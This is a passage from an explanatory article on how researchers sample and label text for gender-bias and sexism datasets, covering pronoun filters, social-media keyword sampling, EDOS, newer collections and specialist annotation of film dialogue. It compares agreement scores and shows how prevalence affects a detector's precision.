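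The filters depend on programs and dictionaries that make mistakes. Hitti and colleagues knew that resolvers handle some gendered pronouns better than others, but they thought this mattered little because they needed to know only that a pronoun had an antecedent (the word it refers back to). They were partly right, since a sentence usually stays in the pool when the resolver links "her" to the wrong noun, but it is lost when the resolver finds no link at all.

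*Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021), which introduced BUG, gives some idea of how often resolvers fail to link pronouns correctly. A newer resolver scored 65.1% on 1,720 human-checked sentences. It scored 10.2 points higher on masculine pronouns than on feminine ones, and its score fell towards chance as the distance between the pronoun and its antecedent grew. The figures don't separate wrong links from missing ones, but a search that starts with a resolver probably misses more cases of generic "she" than of generic "he", and more long sentences than short ones.

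The dictionary step may lose some generic "she" sentences too. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) tested a similar method, which counts gendered words in a noun's first few definitions. With WordNet as the only dictionary, the method correctly classified 83% of 134 nouns chosen for their clear gender status, but only 63% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia articles. The second set was deliberately hard, because it included only nouns that at least one of three dictionaries had marked as gendered.

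Some of the mistakes affect which sentences the filter keeps. WordNet defines "businessman" as "a person engaged in commercial or industrial business", so a look-up treats the word as neutral and "A businessman should know his costs" reaches the labellers. Bartl and Leavy added a rule for words ending in "-man", but Hitti and colleagues do not describe one. A vote among the three dictionaries made the opposite mistake and classed "nurse" as feminine. If the Lesk algorithm chose a sense with the same fault, the filter would remove "A nurse should rest when she can", which is the kind of sentence the search was meant to find.

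### Film reviews and rule books

Before turning to the books, Hitti and colleagues tried the filters on 15,000 film reviews from IMDB. Of the 180,119 sentences in the reviews, 7,876 (4.4%) passed. This was a higher pass rate than the books later had, but most of the 1,000 sentences that labellers checked were poor candidates because they were about particular characters, actors or directors.

The cause is that no filter checks whether a noun refers to one person or to a whole class of people, and grammar often doesn't show which is meant. "The detective loses his partner" passes all five filters because it has a gendered pronoun, a neutral noun and no name, although the detective is a man in a particular film. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) describes an annotation project that had the same difficulty with legal wording such as "A judge must certify that he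 has familiarized himself with...". It calls telling the two readings apart "a complex problem", and its guidelines gave annotators no special rule for such pronouns. In the work of Hitti and colleagues, the choice of source separates many of the cases that the filters can't.

The nine books contained 1,627 candidates, or 2.9% of their sentences. (The paper's text gives 2.7%, but its table has the correct figure.) Labellers marked 808 of the candidates as Gender Generalizations and 819 as something else. The last column below is the product of the two percentages that the researchers report for each book.

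| Text | Sentences | Passed the filters | Candidates labelled biased | Biased share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Common Law* | 6,101 | 5.8% | 53.8% | 3.1% |
| *Business Hints for Men and Women* | 2,162 | 4.0% | 63.6% | 2.5% |
| *Practical Mind-Reading* | 948 | 4.5% | 55.8% | 2.5% |
| Magna Carta | 407 | 4.4% | 55.5% | 2.4% |
| Boy Scouts handbook | 6,330 | 3.6% | 61.2% | 2.2% |
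| Beekeeping manual | 4,430 | 4.0% | 36.5% | 1.5% |
| Girl Scouts handbook | 7,687 | 1.9% | 51.7% | 1.0% |
| US Constitution, with commentary | 21,920 | 2.2% | 44.3% | 1.0% |
| *Federalist Papers* | 5,981 | 1.5% | 27.0% | 0.4% |

Even among texts picked for the same reason, the highest rate was nearly eight times the lowest. The beekeeping manual has many candidates, but only a small share are biased, perhaps because it calls a queen bee "she".

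Some sentences from the two Scout handbooks, which together supplied about a quarter of the 808 biased sentences, may also have been wrongly labelled as biased. In a handbook written for an organisation of boys, the "his" in "A scout must keep his word" is accurate. Labellers who see only that sentence can't know this, and because "scout" is a neutral word, they would take "his" as a generic pronoun. A program trained on their labels can't make the distinction either. Hitti and colleagues don't report how many of the handbook sentences are about scouts, so the size of the problem is unknown.

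### How sure the labellers were

The labellers worked on Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing website. As precautions, Hitti and colleagues admitted only contributors whom the site rated as experienced, turned off its translation tool, required at least two minutes on each page of ten sentences, and let no one judge more than 100 sentences. Contributors labelled each sentence "Gender Generalization", "not a Gender Generalization" or "problematic sentence". They used the third label for sentences that were ungrammatical or had no human being in them.

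The main safeguard was a set of 20 gold questions, sentences that experts on gender and language had already labelled. Each page contained some of them, and a contributor's judgments counted only if at least 80% of their answers to the gold questions were right. This rule removed 1,242 of the 6,123 judgments and left exactly three for each candidate.

Even these screened labellers often disagreed. All three gave the same label to only 637 of the 1,627 sentences (39%), and the other 990 were decided by a two-to-one vote. Three people tossing coins would all agree on 25% of sentences, so 39% is not a strong result. Hitti and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 61.14% without naming a formula. This looks like a plain percentage of agreement, because about 59% of all pairs of judgments match. If labellers used the two main labels about equally often, as the near-even final split suggests,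 a chance-corrected score would be only about 0.2.

Hitti and colleagues then checked 108 sentences themselves, twelve from each book, and found 75% of the labels correct. The labels were right for 70.4% of the Gender Generalizations and 79.6% of the rest. Sentences wrongly marked as Gender Generalizations usually contained some other kind of gender bias, so they would do little harm in a dataset that only labels sentences as biased or unbiased. Sentences wrongly marked as free of Gender Generalizations tended to be long, with several pronouns for different people. These errors are more serious because a detector could learn to treat long sentences as unbiased.

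### How rare generic pronouns are

The counts allow an estimate of how much text a dataset builder would have to read without filters:

808 / 55,966 ≈ 1.4%

At that rate, finding 1,000 biased examples would mean labelling about 69,000 unfiltered sentences. About half of the filtered candidates are biased, so labelling about 2,000 of them would be enough. With three judgments per sentence at 12 seconds each, the fastest pace permitted, the labelling would take about 690 hours without filters and about 20 hours with them. The builder still needs about 69,000 sentences of suitable text either way, but with filters, people read only about 2,000 of them.

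The filters also improve the negative examples, much as the search for gendered vocabulary did for CORGI-PM. Most of the 819 rejected candidates have a gendered pronoun and a neutral noun, as the biased ones do.

The figure of 1.4% is only a rough estimate of prevalence, since some of its errors make it too high and others make it too low. It leaves out every biased sentence that the filters wrongly removed. Hitti and colleagues don't report a check of the 54,339 discarded sentences, so the number of biased ones is unknown. If just 1% were biased, they would add 543 to the 808 and raise the rate to 2.4%. Labelling a few hundred discarded sentences, chosen at random, would have given a useful estimate of how many were biased.

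Mistakes in the labels have a smaller effect because they partly cancel out. If the 108 checked sentences are typical, 70.4% of the 808 positive labels are correct and 20.4% of the 819 negative labels are wrong. About 736 of the candidates would then actually be positive, and the rate would be 1.3%. The mix of books matters more, since the annotated Constitution supplied 39% of all the sentences and has a low rate. If each book counted equally, the average would be about 1.8%.

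The 1.4% figure is probably too high for ordinary modern prose, because Hitti and colleagues picked texts in which they expected generic pronouns. Many of those texts are also old, and usage has changed since. Paterson (2011), in *The use and prescription of epicene pronouns*, took samples of British newspapers and general prose from around 2006 and matched every "he" and "they" to its antecedent by hand. Singular "they" was more common than generic "he" in both samples. The shift was visible earlier in speech. Newman (1998), in *What Can Pronouns Tell Us?*, found that English speakers used "they" in 60% of references back to one person of unknown sex, and "he" in 25%.

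Newman also found that pronoun choice depended partly on the sex people associate with a role. A single rate for all nouns therefore hides a good deal of variation, and an unbalanced list of roles could make generic "he" look more or less common than it is.

### Searching for occupations directly

Doughman and Khreich searched for the same kind of sentence more directly. They used the pattern "A [occupation] * [pronoun]", where the asterisk stands for the words in between, and took the occupations from a list of 1,156. For instance, "A plumber * he" matches "A plumber should turn off the water before he starts". The search doesn't need a resolver or a name recogniser, and the list of occupations largely replaces the dictionary filter. Starting with "A" also slightly reduces the problem with film reviews, because "a detective" is more likely than "the detective" to mean detectives in general.

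"A" can also introduce a particular person, as in "A plumber said he had found the ring". This may be why Doughman and Khreich found that questions yielded more generic pronouns than statements did. Someone who asks "Does a plumber need a licence before he can start work?" is almost certainly asking about plumbers in general. Searching for questions is therefore an easy way to find more biased sentences. But if most of the biased examples in a dataset are questions, a detector trained on it may treat the question form as a sign of bias and do badly on manuals and contracts, which consist mostly of statements.

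The pattern also ignores grammar, so it matches "A nurse told the patient that he could go home", where "he" refers to the patient. Even a search that uses much more grammatical information makes this mistake. To build the BUG dataset, Levy and colleagues wrote 14 patterns that specify the grammatical relations between a profession and a pronoun, such as an officer who "distinguished himself", and kept only sentences with one of 183 professions. When 17 annotators checked 1,700 of these sentences, they found that the pronoun referred to the person with that profession in 85% of them.

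Levy and colleagues also examined 30 of the errors. In two-thirds of them, only the meaning of a noun showed whom the pronoun referred to. One example begins "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right". Grammatically, "her" could refer to the physician, but a reader understands that the autonomy is Ann's. If "job" replaced "autonomy", "her" would more naturally refer to the physician. Other errors came from "his/her", which can easily be counted as a gendered choice in a search for gendered pronouns. The asterisk in Doughman and Khreich's query probably lets in more errors about whom a pronoun refers to than a grammatical pattern does, because the words it stands for may mention other people.

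Web search engines place further limits on such queries. Kilgarriff's *Googleology is Bad Science* acknowledges that linguists like the web as a source because it is enormous, free and mostly made of language. According to the blog The Lousy Linguist (2008), Kilgarriff objects to reaching it through search engines because they don't label words by part of speech or group the forms of a word together, allow only simple queries, and cap the number of queries and results. The cap on queries matters because pairing 1,156 occupations with just "he" and "she" already takes 2,312 queries.

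Doughman and Khreich ended up with 700 sentences, which they later augmented. The original 700 cover only 29 occupations, or 2.5% of the list, with an average of 24 sentences each. A detector could do well on such data by memorising which occupations appear in biased sentences. To rule this out, a tester would have to keep some occupations out of the training data and test the detector on them.

Nine graduate annotators marked the pronoun in each sentence and the person it referred to. The first version of the paper (January 2022) reports agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 to 0.88, and the second (February 2023) as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. The two results are compatible, since the kappas probably come from different pairs of annotators.

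These scores are far better than the roughly 0.2 estimated for the Project Gutenberg sentences, but the tasks were different. Finding a gendered pronoun is easy. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, five people who marked gendered pronouns in archive descriptions agreed with one another at an average F1 of 0.957. Linking the pronoun to a person is harder, but two annotators who did this for 200 BUG sentences agreed on 95.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The labellers on Figure Eight also had to decide whether the sentence was about people in general, often in long legal prose. Annotators who agree on the pronoun and its referent may still disagree on that decision.

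### What each search misses

The table applies the two methods to some invented sentences, all of which use "he" or "his" for a person of unspecified gender.

| Wording | Five filters | Occupation query |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose a lawyer carefully. He must keep his promises." | Missed: the second sentence has only pronouns | Missed, unless the search runs past the full stop |
| "A neighbour should mind his own business." | Found | Missed: not an occupation |
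| "Every programmer must carry his laptop." | Found | Missed: no "a" |
| "Before he signs, a lawyer should read the contract." | Found, if the resolver links "he" to a later noun | Missed: the pronoun comes first |
| "Anyone who calls should leave his number." | Missed, if the filter counts "anyone" as a pronoun | Missed: not an occupation |

The first row is a problem for any method that treats sentences separately. A manual may introduce "the operator" once and then use "he" for a whole page, and only the sentence that contains the noun can become an example. Running the resolver on whole paragraphs would recover some of the other sentences, but resolvers do worse when the pronoun is far from its noun. Labellers would also need to see the whole paragraph, which would take them longer.

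Paterson's newspaper sample suggests how much the occupation query's wording misses. Among 851 uses of "they" and its other forms, only 26 referred to a single person. Seven of these referred back to a word such as "anyone", two to a phrase such as "every programmer", seven to a phrase such as "a programmer" and ten to a phrase such as "the programmer". The query requires "A", so it fits only phrases such as "a programmer", about a quarter of the 26, and only when the noun is an occupation. The sample is small and concerns "they", but a writer could have used generic "he" in the same places. A detector trained only on sentences from the query would have no examples of the other three wordings.

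## Sampling social media for sexist posts

Open sexism is easier to search for than generic "he", which looks the same in biased and unbiased sentences. Much openly sexist text contains a slur, a stock phrase or a hashtag. Social media also offers a huge supply of short posts, which researchers could download cheaply until 2023. These two advantages are probably the main reason most English data on gender bias consist of sexist posts. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, cite a count in which English accounts for 41.3% of datasets on gendered abuse online, against 12.7% each for Spanish and Arabic.

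Dataset builders have to search for sexist posts because these are a small share of all posts. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, cite an estimate that all abuse could make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online content, and sexism is only part of that. The rate was even lower in a representative sample of 45,000 posts from Kenya, which Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues considered as a source. It contained only 17 cases of gender-based abuse as they define it. At that rate, a builder would have to read about 2.6 million posts to find 1,000 examples.

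Dataset builders therefore use boosted sampling, which means choosing posts by keyword, community or classifier score so that more of them are sexist than in a random sample. The method affects which kinds of sexism the dataset contains and what else the sexist posts have in common.

### Keywords and stock phrases

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and noted which terms recurred in hateful tweets. They then collected tweets for two months using 17 search terms. Some were insults, such as "feminazi", and some came from arguments about feminism, such as "notallmen". Others concerned race or religion, because the dataset also covers racism. Another term, "MKR", was the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The search returned 136,052 tweets. Waseem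 and Hovy labelled 16,914 of them, marking 3,383 (20%) as sexist.

The cooking show's hashtag, "#mkr", is the third most frequent word in the sexist tweets, and "kat", the name of a contestant, is the fifth. When Waseem and Hovy trained a simple classifier on short strings of letters, "kat" was also the fifth-strongest sign of sexism. They recognised this as an effect of their sampling. The name can help a classifier detect sexism only in tweets about that series of the show.

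The show may even have influenced the labels. A gender studies student reviewed them as an outside annotator, and her disagreements were mostly about sexism. For example, Waseem and Hovy labelled a complaint about "horrible #lemontarts" on the show as sexist, although without the hashtag most readers would see only an opinion about dessert. The student did not think the tweet was sexist.

Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, objected that the 2016 dataset contained only hostile sexism. They searched Twitter for benevolent sexism using phrases that often accompany it, including "smart for a girl", "as good as a man" and "love of a woman", and hashtags such as "#womensday". They collected 95,292 tweets and judged 7,205 of them to be benevolently sexist. Most of these were retweets, and removing the duplicates left 712 distinct tweets, about one for every 134 collected.

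For the hostile and non-sexist classes, Jha and Mamidi reused the tweets from 2016. Their combined dataset has 2,254 different hostile tweets and 712 benevolent ones, but these counts depend on the size of two separate searches, so they can't be used to judge which kind of sexism is more common.

Combining the two searches also made the benevolent tweets easy to recognise. One classifier, which used only word frequencies, had an F1 of 0.80 on benevolent sexism and 0.48 on hostile sexism, although the benevolent kind is supposed to be subtler. The search phrases are probably the reason. "Think like man" and "act like man" are the two most frequent three-word sequences in the benevolent tweets (with small words removed), and both echo the search phrase "like a man". A detector could separate the classes by learning which search had found each tweet. Jha and Mamidi acknowledged that their method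 was biased towards the initial search terms and had probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism.

Samory and colleagues used an even narrower search. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, they collected tweets that open with the disclaimer "call me sexist, but". They also altered tweets to make harder examples.

### Two shared tasks

Several of the best-known datasets come from shared tasks, competitions in which organisers release labelled texts and teams submit their detectors' answers for a separate test set. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* (2018) describes three ways of collecting tweets:

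- downloading new tweets that contained chosen keywords, mostly slurs
- monitoring the accounts of likely victims, such as prominent feminists
- downloading the past tweets of people who openly declared hatred of women in their profiles

The two account-based methods can find misogyny that contains no slur. But the organisers then selected tweets in which several keywords occurred together, which probably removed much of that misogyny. Six experts labelled the selected tweets. The English part has 4,000 training tweets and 1,000 test tweets, about 45% of them misogynous.

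An advantage of searching for slurs is that the negative examples contain them too, so a detector can't do well just by spotting slurs. In one of the organisers' examples, a gendered insult aimed at the male footballer Giorgio Chiellini counts as non-misogynous.

The English task proved difficult. The best of 26 entries classified 70.4% of the test tweets correctly, while always answering "not misogynous" would have been right on 54%. One reason may be that the training and test tweets contained different mixes of the kinds of misogyny. Slurs with no larger purpose fell from 57% of the misogynous tweets in training to 31% in the test, while assertions of male superiority rose from 8% to 27%.

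EXIST, a shared task first held in 2021, extended the search to posts in Spanish and to Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. Its 11,345 posts were split about evenly between Spanish and English. All 6,977 training posts came from Twitter, but the test set combined 3,386 tweets with 982 Gab posts, so it partly tested whether detectors worked on a new platform. Kirk and colleagues, who reviewed earlier work on sexism, say such data is mostly collected using keywords, such as slurs and sexist hashtags.

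EXIST's definition of a positive example is unusually broad. ODESIA's *Sexism identification*, a page on a Spanish benchmark site, explains that a tweet counts if it is sexist, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. "My boss told me to smile more, and I'm sick of it" would therefore be positive. This label suits someone who wants to find every discussion of sexism, but it is wrong for an editor or moderator who wants to find sexist wording, because the detector would also learn to flag complaints about sexism.

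### Reddit communities, and a misleading accuracy score

Another approach is to choose forums first and then label what people write there. For *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (2021), Guest, Vidgen and colleagues began with 12 subreddits (Reddit's topic-based forums) that earlier research had identified as misogynistic. They added 22 that the moderators of those forums recommended, some of which were not misogynistic, such as one where people ask feminists questions. Each week for 11 weeks, they collected the full discussions of the 20 most popular posts in each subreddit. They also took one discussion from each of 71 random subreddits so that the dataset would include some ordinary conversation. These discussions made up 16% of the dataset.

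Guest and colleagues trained six annotators. Two or three of them labelled each comment, reading the comments in the order they appeared in the discussion. The annotators discussed any differences in their labels at weekly meetings until they agreed. Their initial agreement on whether a comment was misogynistic was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49.

The final dataset has 6,567 labels, of which 10.6% are for misogyny, a low share for forums chosen for their misogyny and much lower than AMI's 45%. But the misogyny is more varied. Among comments that demean women, the annotators marked 182 cases as implicit and 103 as explicit, and the most frequent slur appeared only 43 times. A search for slurs would have missed many of these comments.

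Guest and colleagues summarise their detectors' performance with an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.43. Both figures are correct but come from different versions of BERT, a pretrained language model. In the weighted version, mistakes on misogynistic comments counted for more during training. The table below gives precision, recall and F1 for the misogynistic class, and its last row shows the results for a program that flags nothing.

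| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based classifier | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| BERT, unweighted | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| BERT, weighted | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Always "not misogynistic" | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | – |

Only 103 of the test set's 1,277 entries are misogynistic, so a program that flags nothing is right 92% of the time. The weighted BERT finds 52 of the 103 but also flags 86 harmless entries, making 137 mistakes in all, 34 more than the program that flags nothing. It has the lowest accuracy of the four but the highest F1. The unweighted BERT's accuracy of 0.93 is only about one percentage point better than flagging nothing, and it misses 70% of the misogynistic entries.

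Of the weighted model's 86 false alarms, 83 were ordinary comments that referred to women in some way. Guest and colleagues concluded that the model associated content about women too closely with abuse of women. Many of the comments it missed make sense only in context. One mocks somebody's "tiny brains", and only the earlier discussion shows that the target is women. The annotators had read that discussion, but it was not part of the model's input.

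### EDOS: six ways of choosing posts

Kirk and colleagues combined most of these methods to build EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism). They define sexism as explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender. This includes backhanded compliments but excludes sexism against men and, in most cases, generic pronouns.

They started with a million entries each from Gab and Reddit. They drew the Gab posts at random from a set of 34 million. For Reddit, they listed 81 subreddits likely to contain sexism and kept the 24 with at least 100,000 comments, to avoid the private slang of small groups. They sorted these into four kinds of community, such as "incels" (men who resent women for their own lack of sexual partners) and "pick-up artists", and drew 250,000 comments from each kind.

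From each pool they then selected 10,000 entries for labelling, by six methods:

1. 1,000 entries with a sexist keyword, usually a slur.
2. 1,000 with a sexist keyword and a topical one, such as "she" or "girl".
3. 1,000 spread evenly over the range of toxicity scores given by Perspective, an automatic tool for rating comments. They sorted entries into ten bands by score and took 100 from each.
4. 1,000 spread in the same way over the scores of a sexism classifier that they had trained themselves.
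5. 1,000 on which Perspective and their own classifier disagreed strongly, by at least 0.8.
6. 5,000 with a topical keyword, chosen with the help of Perspective's other scores, such as its rating for attacks on identity.

Methods 3 and 4 are useful because they include posts that the programs rated harmless. If a classifier gives low scores to subtle sexism, taking only the highest-scoring posts would exclude it, whereas sampling across the range of scores may include some of it. Method 5 looks for posts that are sexist but polite, or rude but not sexist. The classifier still carries over some biases from earlier datasets, since Kirk and colleagues trained it on seven of them, including AMI, EXIST and the Reddit data of Guest and colleagues.

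Because of methods 2 and 6, at least 60% of the entries contain a topical word such as "girl". Many harmless posts in the dataset therefore mention women, which should make models trained on it less likely to repeat the weighted BERT's mistake. But fewer of the methods could select sexist posts that mention women only indirectly.

Nineteen trained women labelled the entries, with three annotators for each entry. If the three disagreed about whether an entry was sexist, an expert decided. For the type of sexism, two matching labels were enough. Kirk and colleagues chose trained annotators after a trial on 200 entries they had already labelled. The crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 96% of the sexist entries but only 4% of the others, so it labelled nearly everything sexist. The trained annotators' majority vote was right on 96% of all the entries. This comparison probably favours the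 trained annotators too much, since they seem to have been hired after passing a test on the same 200 entries, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Of the 20,000 entries, 4,854 (24%) are sexist. They fall into four categories and 11 classes.

| Category | Class | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm | 80 |
| | Encouraging harm | 363 |
| Derogation | Descriptive attacks | 1,024 |
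| | Aggressive and emotive attacks | 961 |
| | Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 286 |
| Animosity | Casual use of gendered slurs | 910 |
| | Gender stereotypes and "immutable" differences | 596 |
| | Backhanded compliments | 91 |
| | Condescending explanations or advice | 68 |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 |
| | Supporting discrimination against women as a group | 368 |

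Even with 20,000 labelled entries and six sampling methods, the rarest class, condescending explanations, has only 68 examples, 47 of them for training and 14 for the final test. The backhanded compliments that Jha and Mamidi looked for are almost as rare. Kirk and colleagues chose not to even out the classes because some kinds of sexism are less common than others. That is reasonable, but a builder using the same process would need to label about 294,000 entries to get 1,000 condescending explanations.

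The competition's three tasks were to decide whether an entry is sexist, name its category, and name its class. Kirk and colleagues scored each task by macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Task | Possible answers | Always the commonest answer | Best baseline | Best competition result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 2 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Category | 4 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
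| Class | 11 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

These scores are macro F1, so they are not comparable with the F1 of 0.43 on the Reddit data, which covers only the misogynistic class. A program that never flags anything would also get a macro F1 of 0.43 here, because the measure includes performance on harmless posts. The weighted BERT of Guest and colleagues would have a macro F1 of about 0.69.

The January 2023 results show that the detailed tasks were much harder. *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth, 2023) describes a typical entry, which took a majority vote among several models. It came 34th of 84 on the first task, with a macro F1 less than 0.04 below the winner's, but was 0.13 behind on the 11-class task. The detailed tasks were harder partly because examples were scarce. Macro F1 also gives each class equal weight, so the 14 condescending explanations in the test set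 count as much as the 205 descriptive attacks, and a few lucky guesses can noticeably change the score.

Unlabelled posts made up for some of the shortage. The best baseline was DeBERTa, another pretrained language model. Kirk and colleagues first trained it further on the raw text of the two million pooled entries. The extra training made no difference to the yes-or-no task, but it raised the score on the 11 classes from 0.15 to 0.32. A smaller model gained much less.

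The hardest entries were mostly subtle ones. The ten best systems all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test entries, and 62% of these were sexist posts that they had missed. One was a joke about a smart car that won't start when the wife is in the driving seat. In an earlier competition on hate speech, 89% of the leading systems' errors were false alarms. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to their more varied sampling. This is plausible, though the two competitions also differed in their definitions and platforms. Of 100 shared errors that Kirk and colleagues checked by hand, 24 were mistakes in the labels.

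### What boosted sampling does to a detector

The share of positive examples in these datasets depends mainly on how the builders chose the posts.

| Dataset | How the builders chose posts | Share labelled sexist or misogynistic |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Search terms | 20% |
| AMI, English part | Keywords and accounts | 45% |
| Guest and colleagues | Reddit communities | 8% of test entries |
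| EDOS | Six methods combined | 24% |

None of these figures is an estimate of how common sexism is on a platform. Waseem and Hovy left their classes unbalanced to make the data as realistic as possible, but their search had already made sexist tweets far more common than they would be in a random sample.

A high share makes training easier, but it also makes a detector look more precise than it will be in use. Suppose that a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, meaning that it flags 5% of the harmless posts. If π is the share of posts that are sexist, then

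precision = 0.80π / (0.80π + 0.05(1 − π))

The table applies this to 10,000 posts, first with the share in EDOS and then with a share of 1%.

| | 24% sexist | 1% sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist posts | 2,400 | 100 |
| Sexist posts flagged | 1,920 | 80 |
| Harmless posts | 7,600 | 9,900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 380 | 495 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The same detector, shown in both columns, is right in five of every six flags on the boosted test set but only one in seven on the ordinary stream, where there are far more harmless posts that it can flag by mistake. To reach a precision of 0.83 on the ordinary stream with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0016, some 30 times lower than its current rate.

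In practice, both rates would probably change too. Harmless posts in a boosted dataset are unusually hard to classify, since many contain slurs or discuss women, while most posts in an ordinary stream are about something else. The false-positive rate might therefore be well below 0.05, and precision would fall less than it does in the table. Recall might also be lower, because an ordinary stream contains kinds of sexism that the builders' searches missed. Testing on the boosted data can't show whether either change would occur.

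The remedy is to label a random sample as well and use it only for testing. This is expensive but possible. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 5,000 posts would contain about 50 sexist ones, enough for a rough estimate of recall, and the other 4,950 would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Guest and colleagues moved in this direction by including random subreddits, although they took only the most popular post from each.

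### Newer collections

Collecting posts has become slower and more improvised since Twitter (now X) ended free access. In *MISO-BR*, Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) could not afford the official service for their corpus of Brazilian Portuguese, so they used a program that copied posts from X's web pages. They had to add random pauses after X temporarily blocked their account. For posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues typed keywords into X's search bar by hand and scrolled through the results while a script saved them. Both datasets are small, with 896 and 3,022 items respectively. Neither is in English, but anyone collecting new English posts from X now faces the same obstacles.

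The main new step in MISO-BR is using a large language model to filter posts before annotation. Passos and colleagues collected 614 posts by following prominent people and searching for words associated with misogyny. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the posts into neutral, toxic and misogynistic. Three annotators labelled the 355 posts classified as toxic or misogynistic, along with 461 comments from an older corpus. Nobody checked the 259 posts classified as neutral, so any misogynistic posts among them are missing from the dataset. The grammatical filters for generic pronouns had the same weakness.

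The older corpus created another problem because it supplied many of the harmless comments, including 81 that Passos and colleagues added at the end to make the two classes equal, while the posts from X were more often misogynistic. A detector can therefore score well partly by telling the two sources apart, as it could with the tweets of Jha and Mamidi. MISO-BR does record the source of each item, so other researchers can measure the effect by testing a detector on each source separately, or by training a program to guess the source from the text and checking its accuracy.

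Passos and colleagues are also unusually explicit that deliberate sampling distorts the share of misogyny in a dataset, and that builders must tell users how. They published their search strategy, the instructions given to the language model and the number of items lost at each stage, and they warn against using the corpus to estimate how common misogyny is on X. Their best detector's precision is 0.84 on their balanced test set, but they calculate that it would fall to 0.22 if 5% of posts were misogynistic and to 0.05 if 1% were. They therefore recommend using such a detector only to assist human moderators.

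For *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues tried to depend less on keywords by asking the people affected for examples. Local organisations ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, where anyone could forward abuse they had seen. These reports can include local insults and indirect threats that an outsider would not think to search for. But people used the tiplines much more in some regions than in others, so the researchers added posts from keyword searches.

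They also used active learning to decide which of about 19,000 collected items to label. Annotators first labelled a small, varied batch. A program trained on these labels then selected items that it classified with low confidence or that differed from those already labelled, and the annotators labelled these next. Repeating this makes good use of a few annotators' time and exposes them to less abuse. It also fills the dataset with borderline cases, so the share of abuse among the labelled items depends on the program's selections as well as on the keywords. The researchers state that they did not design their data to be representative of online content.

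*Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) presents a new labelled dataset with guidelines based on several decades of psychological research on sexism, and compares them with the dataset and guidelines of Guest and colleagues. Better guidelines can correct the labels on collected posts, but a dataset will still lack any sexist posts that the search missed.

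## Specialist annotation of film dialogue and archive catalogues

Two teams looked for gender bias outside social media, in text where it is often too subtle to find by searching for slurs. In *Biasly*, Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) labelled dialogue from recent American films, and Havens and colleagues labelled descriptions from a university archive's catalogue. Each team hired a few people who had studied language, gender or archives and paid them by the hour.

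### Choosing the text

Sheppard and colleagues wanted examples of misogyny in everyday speech. They worried that in posts from Twitter, Reddit or Gab, the blatant examples would outweigh the subtle ones during training. They considered collections of business e-mail but found too little misogynistic language to analyse. Film subtitles contained enough of both blatant and subtle misogyny, and screenwriters try to make dialogue sound like conversation.

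They kept American films from the previous ten years and dropped documentaries and films set in the past, such as westerns, because what counts as acceptable language changes over time. They also dropped films whose subtitles were entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case, because this hides distinctions like the one between "Black woman" and "black woman". Only some subtitles marked a change of speaker, so the team removed those marks. A program then cut the text into separate blocks of three sentences.

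Three sentences usually give a reader some idea of who "she" is, but they can be hard to follow without speaker marks. For example, the block "She needs my support. Girl could you give us a second? Really?" could come from one, two or three people.

To choose 10,000 blocks, the team used five neutral keywords and a random sample.

| How the team chose the block | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| Contains "she" | 20% |
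| Contains "her" | 20% |
| Contains "herself" | 10% |
| Contains "women" | 10% |
| Contains "woman" | 10% |
| Random | 30% |

None of these words is an insult, so the search did not favour openly hostile lines. It also returned many harmless blocks about women, as the topical keywords did for EDOS. The random blocks were meant to catch remarks addressed to a woman as "you". They could also have shown roughly how common misogyny is in films, but Sheppard and colleagues give no separate count for them.

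Havens and colleagues took the first 20% of the archive catalogue at the University of Edinburgh, without searching it for bias. Archivists there had already noticed gender bias and were trying to reduce it. The sample contains 11,888 descriptions, with 24,474 sentences and about 400,000 words. The text came from four fields: titles, biographies and histories, summaries of contents, and notes on how staff had processed a collection. Dated descriptions range from 1896 to 2020, but most records have no date, so a detector can't easily learn which wording is old.

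### What the annotators did

Sheppard and colleagues hired ten annotators, five from gender studies and five from linguistics, at 25 Canadian dollars an hour. Three annotators, including at least one from each field, labelled each block. The annotators also helped write the list of types. In a pilot round without a list, they noted which beliefs about women a text expressed. A workshop then turned their notes into twelve types, including trivialisation, sexualisation and stereotypes.

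Each annotator had up to four tasks:

1. **Yes or no.** Could the text be perceived as misogynistic? "Unclear" was allowed as a last resort.
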